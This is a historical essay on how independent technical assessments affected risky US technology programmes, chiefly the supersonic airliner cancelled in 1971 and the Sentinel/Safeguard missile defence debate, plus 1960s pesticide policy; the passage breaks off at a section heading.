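# Independent technical assessment and its power to stop or change risky technology programmes

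## What technical assessment is and how it can affect a programme

Governments and companies sometimes ask outside experts whether a costly or dangerous technology will work, what it will cost and what harm it may do. In 1969 a panel of such experts told President Richard Nixon to end the federal programme to build a supersonic airliner. Nixon continued the programme, and Congress ended it two years later without having seen the panel's report.

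It is hard to say whether the assessment stopped the airliner. The document stayed secret, but the panel's chairman, the physicist Richard Garwin, had argued against the airliner in public hearings, and by then many other people wanted the programme cancelled. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel describe the case in *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent* (1974), their book on American science advisers.

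A programme is a sustained, funded effort to develop a technology. Its sponsor is the agency or company that runs it and benefits if it continues. An independent technical assessment is a study of the technology's workings, costs or harms by people whose pay, appointment and right to speak do not depend on the sponsor. An adverse finding is a documented conclusion that the technology fails to meet its aims or poses a serious hazard.

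The case for outside advisers rests mainly on their independence, since sponsors already employ many experts of their own. In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, Primack and von Hippel argue that information reaches the top of a bureaucracy through several lower-ranking officials, each of whom can delete things and few of whom have anything worthwhile to add. The person at the top therefore needs some advisers who are secure enough in their own posts not to worry about how their advice is received.

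### Four kinds of independence

Independence depends on who pays the assessors, who appoints them, what they may see and what they may publish. Assessors can easily be independent in some of these respects and not in others.

Suppose a transport ministry is developing a pilotless ferry and wants to know whether it can avoid small boats in fog. Parliament pays a group of university engineers from its own budget to assess the ferry, and an engineering academy chooses them, so the ministry controls neither their pay nor their appointment. They can see every test log, but only because they signed an agreement that lets the ministry veto publication. When they find that the ferry fails to detect one kayak in twelve, the ministry withholds their report. A local sailing club pays for its own study, chooses its own people and can publish whatever it likes, but its only evidence is the ministry's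 brochures and what it can see through binoculars.

Real advisers have had the same trouble. In the early 1970s, most of the 24 members of the Defense Science Board, which advised the Secretary of Defense, came from defence-related industries, according to *Advice and Dissent*. Presidents routinely chose science advisers who shared their politics. Shared politics made conversation easier, but Primack and von Hippel worried that it also let political views settle technical questions.

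It can also be unclear whether advisers are free to speak publicly. When members of the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists at the White House, asked whether they should resign before giving Congress their personal views on missile defence, Nixon sent word that they should stay on and that Congress ought to hear them. Garwin (2012) recalls in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* that other White House staff were "undoubtedly unhappy" with the testimony. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, people still thought it "bad taste" for even part-time advisers to join a public debate.

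It also matters whom an assessor is independent from. The committee's members were independent of the Army and the aviation agency, whose programmes they reviewed, but they owed their positions to the president, who decided what happened to their reports.

### Halt, reshape, delay, no effect

Decision-makers halt a programme when they end it or stop it with no date for resuming. They reshape it when they change its aims, design, scale, timing or safeguards while it continues. Delay, in which only the date changes, is the mildest form of reshaping but is common enough to count separately. Sometimes an adverse finding has no effect, but it is risky to conclude this early, because legislators may take up an argument a year after a president dismisses it. A halt can also look like a delay once somebody lifts it.

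Federal pesticide policy in the early 1960s is a good example of reshaping. The Department of Agriculture was responsible for both promoting farming and regulating pesticides, and it ran mass spraying campaigns to wipe out particular insect species. In June 1962 The New Yorker began printing Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, about the damage that DDT and similar chemicals were doing to wildlife and might be doing to people. Garwin, then in his first term on the President's Science Advisory Committee, handed out copies at the committee's next meeting and pressed for a study.

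The resulting panel had nine members, including a conservationist and the head of an agricultural research station. Over eight months they heard from the department, from chemical companies and, for most of a day, from Carson. They concluded that small doses of persistent pesticides could harm wildlife, and perhaps people, over long periods. They wanted to reduce the use of these chemicals in an orderly way, with the goal of eliminating the toxic ones. President Kennedy released the report in May 1963 and said he had already asked the agencies to carry it out.

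Primack and von Hippel credit this report and a broader one two years later with starting to turn federal policy away from mass eradication. Environmental lawyers and scientists needed another decade to curb commercial misuse.

### From a finding to a decision

For a finding to change a programme, assessors need access to the evidence and have to analyse it competently. Somebody then has to disclose the result, it has to reach a body able to act, and that body has to decide to act. A failure at any step can leave the programme unchanged.

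**Access.** Agriculture officials treated pesticide use as all or nothing and refused to discuss the merits of particular chemicals with Kennedy's panel. With newer technologies, the obstacle is often commercial. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), a group of American researchers, reports in *Current and Historical US Capabilities in Critical Technology Assessment* that much of the relevant knowledge is unpublished and held by firms, and that some of it is know-how nobody has written down. The engineers who understand a technology best may also have a stake in it, or work for someone who does.

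Assessors can have good access and still write a bad report. Before Kennedy's panel met, the National Academy of Sciences had two committees on pesticides. Several members of one had close ties to the Department of Agriculture and the manufacturers, and its reports could include only what the relevant subcommittee unanimously approved. The committee's report had two pages on the wildlife that agricultural pest control was killing, when farms were using an estimated 3 billion pounds of pesticide preparations a year. The science-policy scholar Harvey Brooks, whom Primack and von Hippel quote, thought the greatest occupational hazard of advisory committees was "platitudinous consensus."

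**Disclosure.** A secret finding can still persuade the person who asked for it, but that person is then free to misdescribe it to others. In 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced a light missile defence against China. In the same speech he named seven eminent scientists who opposed a heavy defence against the Soviet Union. Primack and von Hippel point out that six of the seven had also opposed the light system, which McNamara did not mention. Because their advice had been confidential, his audience could not easily notice the omission.

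An assessment needs to reach a body able to act on it, and some never do. Garwin quotes a December 1969 letter about Chester Cooper, who had worked for the president's national security adviser while three of the science committee's panels were working on the Vietnam War. Cooper did not learn that the committee existed until he had left for a research institute. A National Academy panel complained that reports often came too late, or ended up "without a recipient other than the public at large."

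While the pesticide panel was still at work, Agriculture officials told its members that they planned to get rid of a beetle in Norfolk, Virginia, by spraying the city with a persistent chemical considerably more toxic than DDT. The panel objected vigorously, but the department had the authority to ignore the objection and sprayed on schedule.

### Advisers and appropriations in the United States

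President Dwight Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its eighteen scientists and engineers served staggered four-year terms and met for two days a month, while about a dozen panels did the detailed work. The committee existed partly to check the sometimes self-serving advice that agencies sent to the White House.

Members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) had high-level security clearances, which gave them unusually good access. Garwin recalls that each year, before the budget decisions, the panel on strategic weapons sent the president a Top Secret memo on what the Army's latest missile defence could do and how an attacker could fool, swamp or destroy it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on one document: "We must get PSAC out of strategy." Nixon abolished the committee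 in early 1973, and Garwin thinks the conflict over missile defence probably contributed.

Congress has its own analysts. The Government Accountability Office investigates how agencies receive and spend public money. It has also published more than thirty technology assessments, which are organised studies, written for decision-makers, of a technology's likely consequences. NNCTA finds that the office's work often takes an accountant's perspective, though a newer science office within it focuses more on the technology itself. The Congressional Budget Office studies research budgets and the costs of regulation, and only occasionally examines the engineering in depth. Until 1995 Congress also had a dedicated Office of Technology Assessment.

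The National Academies are outside government. The 1863 charter of the National Academy of Sciences requires it to investigate any scientific question that a government department asks. The Academies now typically do this through committees of 12 to 18 experts, which take two or three years to produce a consensus report. A programme can continue to receive funding during that time.

None of these bodies can end a programme, but Congress can, usually most easily by cutting off its funding. Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through an appropriation, a vote by Congress that releases public funds. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Congressional Appropriations Process*, distinguishes this from an authorisation, the law that sets up or continues a programme. A programme can be authorised and still receive no money.

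*The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the yearly appropriations cycle. The president is supposed to send Congress a budget request in early February. In each chamber, twelve appropriations subcommittees study the request, typically question officials, and draft the spending bills. The full committees revise the bills before the House and Senate vote on them, and the two chambers then settle their differences. The fiscal year starts on 1 October.

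Agencies may not spend more than Congress has voted and, with limited exceptions, may not refuse to spend that money. Presidents had more freedom to leave money unspent before 1974. In 1966 the Senate added $167.9 million for missile defence that the administration had not asked for, and Primack and von Hippel report that the money went unspent.

This arrangement gives critics a regular chance to stop a programme. Because its sponsor has to win funding every year, opponents need to defeat it only once, and they don't have to pass a law against the technology. Programmes are not always so exposed, though, because Congress sometimes grants money for several years or with no expiry date, and it can pass temporary funding when the regular bills are late.

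Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mostly lacks this opening because private companies pay for most of the work. The sponsor is usually a developer (a company that trains such models), and no legislature votes each year on whether it may continue.

### The problem of proof

A programme that ends after an unfavourable report might have ended anyway. The American biological weapons programme may be an example. Kissinger asked the President's Science Advisory Committee for a study of chemical and biological warfare, and after a panel delivered it, Nixon renounced all offensive biological weapons research. Garwin, who sat on the panel, writes that the technical considerations it took into account were a small part of what was going on at the time, and that the breadth of Nixon's decision surprised the panel.

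There is a stronger case that the panel influenced a smaller decision. Its members asked how the new policy would treat toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and Nixon extended the renunciation to cover them.

Accounts of why the airliner programme ended differ in a similar way. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits the citizens' movement against the airliner and, above all, the sonic boom. Bugos (1976), in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, traces much of the public opposition to a 1968 design change that probably made the boom about 40% more intense. Primack and von Hippel think that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it wanted the money for other priorities, and that expert testimony "clinched the case." Because these explanations are compatible, it is hard to say how much credit the experts deserve.

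Votes before and after a finding are probably the most useful evidence of whether it affected a programme. If a majority holds for years and collapses soon after the finding is published, that at least suggests an effect. The evidence is weaker when an election or a budget squeeze comes in the same months.

The reasons decision-makers gave are also useful, especially when they appear in private papers from before the decision. Public reasons need more careful reading. During the airliner fight, lobbyists gave congressional aides arguments that members could later use to explain why they had changed their minds. A senator who cited an expert may therefore have been persuaded by that expert or just needed a respectable reason to give in public.

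The remaining check is to compare the programme with similar ones. Britain and France also faced a sonic boom and doubtful economics, but they built the Concorde. Those problems were therefore not enough on their own to end a supersonic airliner, and an explanation of the American decision has to include something that was different in the United States. Many things were different, including that a rival aircraft was already flying and that Congress had to vote the money again every year, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

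## The American supersonic airliner, 1963 to 1971

President John F. Kennedy announced the American supersonic airliner on 5 June 1963, the day after Pan American Airways ordered six Anglo-French Concordes. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), had been lobbying for an American aircraft since 1961 and had warned Kennedy that a president might one day have to fly in a foreign one. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) describes the fear of Concorde as a "shield" that supporters could use when their other arguments failed.

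President Kennedy's proposal for a supersonic transport (SST) used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, whose analysts had concluded that "there is no economic justification for an SST program". Even the manufacturers bidding for the work could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large subsonic jets. Kennedy wanted the manufacturers to pay a quarter of the development costs. They complained, and President Lyndon Johnson's administration reduced their share to a tenth.

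### Kennedy's targets and Boeing's design

Kennedy gave Congress design targets and three grounds for redirecting or ending the project: failure to overcome the technical problems, an aircraft that would not cover its costs, or a sonic boom that disturbed the public too much.

A sonic boom is the shock wave that an aircraft produces while it flies faster than sound. People hear it as an explosion, in a strip tens of miles wide under the whole supersonic part of the route. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's officials expected the public to accept booms of 1 psf and expected scattered reactions at 1.5 psf. They likened 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range, and did not consider stronger booms.

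| | Kennedy's target, 1963 | Boeing's design by 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Range | 4,000 miles | Short compared with subsonic jets |
| Boom while accelerating | Under 2 psf | 3.5 psf |
| Boom while cruising | Under 1.5 psf | 2 psf |
| Engine noise | No more than current international jets | 17 decibels above the limit for new jumbo jets |
| Operating cost | Comparable with subsonic jets | In serious doubt, with about twice a Boeing 747's fuel use per seat-mile |

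Much of the growth followed from the failure of Boeing's swing-wing design. A sharply swept wing suits supersonic flight but gives poor lift at low speed. Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with a wing that would spread out for take-off and swing back for cruising. The FAA hoped this would let a medium-sized aircraft make money with a tolerable sonic boom. In 1968 Boeing admitted that the machinery for holding and moving the wing was too heavy.

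A fixed-wing aircraft of the original size would have been less economical. The FAA could have accepted that or cancelled the project, but it chose to build a larger aircraft that spread its costs over more passengers. A larger aircraft is heavier, so it needs more thrust and more lift, and the extra lift makes its sonic boom stronger.

The FAA's choice of engine also contributed to the noise. The agency could easily have compared the noise of the competing engines, but it gave noise little weight and chose General Electric's afterburning turbojet over a quieter design from Pratt and Whitney. In 1966, two years before the swing wing failed, an anonymous official described the agency's priorities to the New York Times: "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

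Richard Garwin later told Congress that whenever Boeing missed a specification, the FAA issued an easier one. In *The Supersonic Transport*, Primack and von Hippel conclude that all three of Kennedy's grounds for stopping the programme had arisen by 1969. However, Kennedy had not given anyone outside the programme the power to enforce them.

### The Oklahoma City test

The FAA had good evidence about the sonic boom quite early. In 1964 it had supersonic aircraft fly over Oklahoma City, a city of about 300,000, eight times a day for five months, producing roughly 1,200 booms with an average overpressure of 1.3 pounds per square foot. Pollsters then asked residents whether they could learn to live with booms of that strength.

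At the end of the 1964 sonic boom test over Oklahoma City, 73% of the residents surveyed said they could live with the booms. More than 15,000 people had complained, and almost 5,000 had claimed damages for broken glass and plaster, for which the government paid $218,000.

If the poll was representative, nearly three-quarters of this medium-sized city would put up with the booms, but about 80,000 people would not. The test booms were also weaker than the ones Boeing's final design would have made. The government's science advisers grew more doubtful that airliners could ever fly supersonically over populated land. The FAA did not share these growing doubts, and many of its market forecasts continued to assume overland flights. In 1968 its programme director, General Jewell Maxwell, still said that people would come to accept the boom as they had accepted the side effects of other advances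 in transport.

### The two reviews of 1969

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and ordered two reviews. A committee of senior officials from several departments carried out one, and Garwin's panel carried out the other. The committee's members included Russell Train of the Interior Department and Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser.

The officials split into working panels, which reported within about a month. One panel found that a "very high percentage" of the people exposed to the sonic boom would consider it intolerable, and it expected lawsuits over airport noise. It also said that water vapour from the exhaust might affect the upper atmosphere. The economics panel doubted that the aircraft could compete with subsonic jets. The panel on foreign trade thought Concorde's prospects were very doubtful, and it expected the American aircraft to worsen the balance of payments, because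 shorter flights would lead more Americans to travel abroad and spend dollars there.

Garwin's panel went further and recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing government support from the prototypes. But airlines and some aeronautical experts sent Nixon more favourable analyses. On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that the programme would continue, because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

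Nixon's one concession to the critics was a promise, though not a very firm one, that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States. In August 1970 he told a group of schoolchildren on television that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half, which would have required supersonic flight over land. The FAA did not ban commercial sonic booms over land until 1972, after the programme had ended.

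The White House tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin pressed for the release of the officials' papers, and they appeared in the Congressional Record on 31 October 1969. Garwin's report came out only after the dispute over the airliner had ended.

In April 1970 Senator William Proxmire, the programme's most persistent opponent, wrote to ask the officials who had served on the review committee whether they had changed their minds. All but DuBridge replied that their views were substantially the same. DuBridge had written in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance." DuBridge, who told one congressman "I am a soldier," now said that he shared the president's faith that American industry could solve the problems.

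DuBridge had seen the evidence and analysed it competently, but he worked for Nixon and was not free to dispute the decision in public. He did mention the Garwin report publicly, and congressional committees then invited Garwin to testify.

### The campaign outside government

By then a public campaign against the sonic boom was three years old. Suisman traces its beginnings to Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautical expert who had been writing against supersonic airliners since the early 1960s. One of Lundberg's articles caught the attention of William Shurcliff, a physicist who helped administer a particle accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In March 1967 Shurcliff and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom.

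Shurcliff ran the league from home on evenings and weekends, without access to secret documents. He mailed newsletters to some 4,000 members using a homemade addressing machine, and sent about 200 newspapers press releases and maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes. His handbook on the sonic boom sold more than 100,000 copies, and the league bought another 10,000 to send to members of Congress, airline officials and others.

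Primack and von Hippel credit Shurcliff, more than any other person, with keeping supersonic airliners from flying over the United States. His league also provided much of the money for the Coalition Against the SST, a lobbying group organised in 1970 by Laurence Moss, a young engineer. Moss had become disenchanted with the aircraft while working at the Department of Transportation, which had taken over responsibility for the programme.

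### The economists and the sponsors

The Coalition and two Senate aides persuaded fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, to publish statements against the aircraft. Of the sixteen economists they approached, only Henry Wallich did not favour ending government support.

William Magruder, who became director of the programme in April 1970, set out the sponsors' case in a speech to the National Press Club. In *The SST and the Good Earth*, Magruder (1970) said the aircraft would carry about two-thirds as many passengers as a 747 but do nearly twice as much work, because it would fly about three times as fast. Passengers would cross oceans in around four hours, before they became uncomfortable. Airlines liked to buy from one manufacturer's range, so a successful Concorde could help Europe sell subsonic jets too. The sponsors also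 expected royalties to repay the government once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft.

The critics attacked these claims one at a time. The productivity estimate left out the aircraft's short range, small cargo capacity and heavy fuel use, and the hours it would spend on the ground like any other airliner. An advertising campaign by unions and manufacturers promised 150,000 jobs, but the Harvard economist Wassily Leontief expected fewer than 3,000 in the near future. When the Department of Transportation sent each congressman a map of the contract money his state would receive, the economist George Eads drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

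By 1971 the government had spent more than $800 million, and supporters argued that cancelling the programme would waste it. Paul Samuelson, who had recently won the Nobel Prize in economics, advised senators to cut their losses, saying that the same argument would be even stronger once another billion had been spent.

The sponsors also offered more research. Magruder announced a $27.6 million programme on noise and the atmosphere, with an environmental council to advise him. Seven of the council's eight named members worked for the federal government, and the eighth chaired an FAA committee.

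One member, George Chatham of the Library of Congress, co-wrote a study for Congress in 1971, also called *The Supersonic Transport*. He and Franklin Huddle suggested that foreign progress might already have made supersonic airliners inevitable, leaving only the question of whose they would be. But they thought a ban on supersonic flight over land would reduce the aircraft's economic advantage.

### Fifty jumbo jets

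Garwin's most quoted argument was about noise beside the runway. The supersonic airliner would produce 125 PNdB (perceived noise decibels, which give extra weight to the pitches people find most annoying), while new subsonic jets were limited to 108. Garwin told Congress that one supersonic airliner would therefore make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

The difference is 17 decibels. Every 10 decibels multiplies sound energy by ten, so 17 decibels multiplies it by 10^1.7, or about 50, the same increase as going from one jet to 50 identical jets. When the Department of Transportation disputed Garwin's comparison at a hearing, the technical witnesses agreed with him.

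A sound with 50 times the energy is 17 decibels higher but seems only a little over three times as loud (about 2^1.7), because each rise of 10 decibels roughly doubles the perceived loudness. Magruder made this point and called the 50-times comparison "scientific mischief." He explained that ten people snapping their fingers at once are about twice as annoying as one.

Garwin's statement was correct, but I doubt many senators knew what 50 jumbo jets would sound like. Someone who remembered only that number would probably have imagined noise more than ten times worse than what people would hear. A fairer statement would also have said that the aircraft would sound three times as loud as the permitted limit, which was still a serious objection.

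Magruder also objected to where Garwin had measured the noise. Garwin's figure applied 2,100 feet to the side of the runway, where Magruder said there were mostly taxiways and parking areas. Because the aircraft would climb quickly, Magruder expected people under its flight path to find it about half as annoying as a Boeing 707. Moss replied that the noise at the side would carry well beyond the airport, and that the aircraft would be as disturbing 15 miles away as a subsonic jet one mile away. The 15-mile figure looks high. If sound weakens only by spreading out, a difference of 17 decibels gives about seven miles, so Moss must have assumed a larger difference or used another method.

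### Water vapour and ozone

Train, who now chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May 1970. He was the only important administration official to give damaging evidence in public. He warned that 500 American supersonic airliners and Concordes, flying at 60,000 to 70,000 feet, could over several years raise the amount of water at that altitude by 50 to 100%. The extra water could warm the Earth's surface, create clouds that blocked sunlight, and destroy some of the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation.

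Exhaust can build up at that height because stratospheric air mixes slowly with the air above and below it. Magruder's estimate of the effect differed greatly from Train's. He said that water vapour would rise only from 3 parts per million to 3.1, and that one severe thunderstorm could put as much water into the stratosphere as 400 of the aircraft making four flights a day.

By March 1971 the debate had shifted to skin cancer. Opponents cited an estimate of 10,000 extra cases a year. William Kellogg, an atmospheric scientist who testified for the programme, described this as one person in 20,000. As with the jumbo jets, each side presented much the same number in the form that suited it. Kellogg added that moving from Washington to Boulder, Colorado, would reduce a person's ozone protection by about as much as the aircraft might.

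Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, published a stronger argument in *Science* in August 1971, five months after Congress stopped the programme. He was worried about nitrogen oxides, which form in hot engines. Nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes nitrogen dioxide, which then reacts with a loose oxygen atom and turns back into nitric oxide. One molecule of nitric oxide can therefore destroy many molecules of ozone.

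In 1974 Primack and von Hippel reported that nitrogen oxides looked much more serious than people had thought in 1969, and water vapour perhaps less so. Later research confirmed the basic chemistry, and Paul Crutzen, who had described it in 1970, shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Estimates of the damage a fleet would do fell sharply in the late 1970s, as chemists revised their measurements of the reactions, and then rose again. Train had therefore been right to want the effects understood before airlines bought large fleets, but Congress had mostly heard about water vapour, the weaker mechanism.

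### The votes

The most detailed record of the votes is by Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*. The main ones went as follows.

| Date | Chamber and question | For the airliner | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1966 | Senate, cut $280 million to $80 million | 58 | 31 |
| October 1967 | Senate, cut $142 million to $1 million | 54 | 19 |
| November 1969 | House, remove all $96 million | 126 | 64 |
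| December 1969 | Senate, remove all funds | 58 | 22 |
| May 1970 | House, procedural vote protecting $290 million | 176 | 162 |
| December 1970 | Senate, remove all $290 million | 41 | 52 |
| March 1971 | House, remove all funds | 203 | 217 |
| May 1971 | Senate, reject an attempt to revive the programme | 37 | 58 |

Primack and von Hippel give the May 1970 vote as 176 to 172, but either count is far closer than the votes of 1969.

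The officials' adverse findings were already public when both chambers voted in late 1969, but the findings had almost no effect. Senators Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson of Washington, Boeing's home state, chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars of other spending, so colleagues had good reason not to oppose them. After the 1967 vote, Magnuson boasted that he could have persuaded half of Proxmire's nineteen supporters to switch sides if he had needed them.

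In 1970 the administration tripled its funding request because Boeing was ready to build prototypes. The first Earth Day, a national day of environmental protests and teaching, took place in April. Garwin and Train testified in May, and environmental groups made the aircraft an issue in the autumn elections. Magnuson and Jackson still called in favours, but an aide to Magnuson said this did not work once the whole country was watching.

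After the December 1970 vote, the House still wanted the aircraft, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on $210 million. Opponents in the Senate then blocked the bill by refusing to end debate. Because the bill funded the whole Department of Transportation, both sides were under pressure to compromise. They agreed to keep the programme going until 30 March 1971 and to hold a separate vote on it before then.

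The House had also changed its rules. Members could previously vote on amendments without having their names recorded, but in March 1971 each member's vote on the aircraft was public. On 18 March the House voted to end the funding, and the Senate agreed on 24 March. In May the House tried to use the $85 million meant for closing down the programme to continue it, but the Senate refused.

### Why Congress changed its mind

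In early 1974 Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress, concentrating on those who had switched sides. Long-standing opponents mostly gave environmental reasons. Members who had switched from support to opposition more often said they liked the idea of the aircraft but objected to its cost or wanted to spend the money on other things, such as public transport. Bell concluded that neither the environmental nor the economic case could have defeated the programme alone.

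This evidence is useful because the members who switched decided the outcome, but it has limits. Many members did not reply, and those who did were explaining themselves three years later. Their reasons were also not always easy to separate. William Spong, a former senator from Virginia, recalled finding the arguments inconclusive and deciding to lean towards the environmentalists until someone proved them wrong.

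Bell's survey fits Primack and von Hippel's emphasis on spending priorities. They argue that a weak economy, a tight budget and the new importance of the environment made it hard to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on an airliner. The argument predates 1970. American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* quotes Representative Bertram Podell, who complained that the government would help people cross the ocean in two hours only to leave them "stuck in traffic jams for three."

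The sonic boom, which Suisman emphasises, helps explain why people outside Washington cared. But by 1970 Nixon had promised to keep supersonic flights away from the American mainland, and the members of Congress who switched sides were talking more about money.

Expert advice probably mattered most because it made the spending look like a bad bargain. If members of Congress had believed that the aircraft would repay its costs and create 150,000 jobs, a tight budget would have been a weaker reason to cancel it. Experts may also have persuaded some members directly. An official of an environmental group said that a 90-minute conversation with Garwin was the biggest influence on Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire, who voted against the aircraft.

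Expert reports alone did not stop the airliner. Before the missile defence votes of 1969, Congress had never seriously challenged a president over a major technology programme, and it reconsidered the airliner only after the project had become a national controversy. Primack and von Hippel think that competent critics speaking publicly might have ended the programme between 1964 and 1968, when it was already becoming clear that the sonic boom was unpopular and the design had shortcomings.

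### Why Britain and France built Concorde

In December 1966 a committee of senior American officials estimated that Concorde's total operating costs would be 15% higher than those of the American design. British officials also had doubts about Concorde's economics, and the Labour government that took office in 1964 reviewed whether to stay in the project.

Britain's treaty with France made leaving the Concorde project difficult. Mary Goldring, business editor of *The Economist*, told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have dropped out years earlier if it had considered only the costs and benefits. She thought the treaty, the loss of face and 60,000 jobs had kept it in. Britain also wanted to join the European Common Market, which France could prevent. Stephen Enke, an American economist who met officials in London and Paris in 1966, reported that the British saw Concorde as part of what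 it would take to avoid a French veto.

The treaty explains Britain's behaviour much better than France's. President Charles de Gaulle wanted Concorde as proof of French technical strength and independence, and Horwitch reports that American officials thought France would build it alone if Britain withdrew. The American programme was also motivated by national prestige, but no foreign partner stood to lose if it ended.

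## The first missile defence debate, 1967 to 1975

In August 1969, the Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard, a missile defence system. Safeguard later shrank from twelve planned sites to one, which closed within months of entering service.

An antiballistic missile (ABM) is meant to destroy an incoming warhead before it reaches its target. The Army had wanted to deploy such missiles since 1960, but official advisers disagreed about them. A Defense Science Board task force (1966) concluded that the United States could quickly build an effective defence against China, and possibly against the Soviet Union. In January 1967 President Johnson asked every past and current presidential science adviser and head of Pentagon research about a defence against the Soviet Union. *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972) reports that they unanimously advised against a nationwide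 defence, though a minority favoured a light one against China.

Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him of an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election, and he overruled his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who had repeatedly refused the Army's requests to deploy a missile defence. As a compromise, McNamara announced Sentinel in 1967, a light defence against China. It would also give some protection against an accidental launch and help protect Minuteman, the American force of nuclear missiles in underground silos.

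Sentinel had two kinds of interceptor, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan had a range of about 400 miles and would explode above the atmosphere. Sprint was a short-range missile that accelerated very quickly and would attack incoming warheads after they re-entered the atmosphere.

### The technical objections

Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Cornell, had long opposed missile defence in his confidential advice to the government. In 1967 he decided to prepare scientists outside government for a public debate, and the Defense Department let him use some previously classified material. In March 1968 he and Richard Garwin published "Anti-Ballistic-Missile Systems" in *Scientific American*. Most of their objections to missile defence concerned how an attacker could respond.

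An attacker could use decoys. Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and clouds of fine wire can confuse the radar. Spartan would have to tell real warheads from decoys or waste interceptors on the decoys. Air resistance strips the decoys away before Sprint has to intercept the warheads, but Sprint protects only the area around it. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, notes that the country had about 200 major urban populations, far too many to defend this way.

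An attacker could also blind the radar. A nuclear explosion at high altitude knocks electrons loose from the air, and the electrons absorb and bend radar waves. One early explosion could hide the warheads that followed, and the defender's own interceptors could cause the same blackout. The radars were also large, few and fragile, so destroying one could make many interceptors useless.

Even a defence that worked perfectly would run out of interceptors if enough warheads arrived. Garwin and Bethe argued that an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. McNamara accepted this reasoning for a Soviet attack, so his case for Sentinel depended on China's missiles staying few and simple.

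### Missiles in the suburbs

Local opponents got much of their technical background from the article, but the public objected mainly to where the missiles would go. Primack and von Hippel describe these objections in *Stopping Sentinel*, another chapter of *Advice and Dissent*. In November 1967 the Army named the first ten areas it would survey for sites, and eight were near major cities. Spartan's range made it unnecessary to put the missiles so close, and the only technical reason to do so was to allow Sentinel to grow into the heavy defence against the Soviet Union that McNamara had rejected.

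In Seattle, the Army wanted to use a base that the city had planned to turn into a park, and university scientists helped the mayor and citizens' groups resist. In Chicago, scientists led the opposition themselves. In October 1968, John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, read in his community newspaper that the missiles were coming to the suburbs. He and his colleagues spent two weeks studying congressional hearings and telephoning the Army before going to the press.

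The physicists were well prepared, although they had no special access. At one briefing an Army colonel refused, "for security reasons", to say how far from Chicago the missiles could be placed. The physicists told reporters afterwards that anyone could work it out from Spartan's published range. When the general in charge of Sentinel said an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible, they quoted a government handbook that said one was always possible. They also handed out maps of the sixty square miles that an exploding warhead would flatten.

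Most of these scientists worried much more about an arms race than about an accident, and some found it disillusioning that the possibility of an accident was what got people's attention. More than 2,000 people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, and Senator Charles Percy of Illinois received up to 1,000 letters a week. In February 1969 Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel pending a review. Henry Kissinger later wrote that the purpose was "to pull the teeth of public criticism."

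### Safeguard and the tied vote

The halt lasted only a few weeks. On 14 March 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, with up to twelve sites away from the cities. The first two, in Montana and North Dakota, would protect Minuteman silos from a Soviet attack. A light defence of the whole population would come later.

The Army kept Sentinel's interceptors and radars for Safeguard, which had a very different job. It asked for two missile-guiding radars at each site, so that one explosion could not blind the whole site, but did not get them. Three days before the announcement of Safeguard, Lee DuBridge relayed the doubts of the President's Science Advisory Committee to Nixon, telling him that the system "can't really do the job".

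Congress had traditionally relied on government experts for advice about weapons, but from 6 March 1969 outside scientists testified before several committees. Safeguard's opponents included all four surviving former presidential science advisers and several people who had run Pentagon research. The administration looked for scientists who would support Safeguard. Spinardi found a memo in which Kissinger listed people who "probably favor the ABM" under the title "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM".

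The two sides mostly answered different questions. Supporters of Safeguard argued that a large new Soviet missile, the SS-9, would soon be able to destroy Minuteman. Critics said that American submarines and bombers could still retaliate and that Safeguard would not save Minuteman anyway.

In early March a White House aide expected Safeguard to lose in the Senate by 58 votes to 42. Nixon lobbied senators heavily, and his officials argued that the United States needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip in arms talks. Laird proposed building two sites to find out whether the system worked. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favour.

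If the aide's estimate was right, the administration gained votes in the months the scientists were testifying. But Congress had for years offered presidents more money for missile defence than they wanted, so a tie was still remarkable.

### How many missiles would survive?
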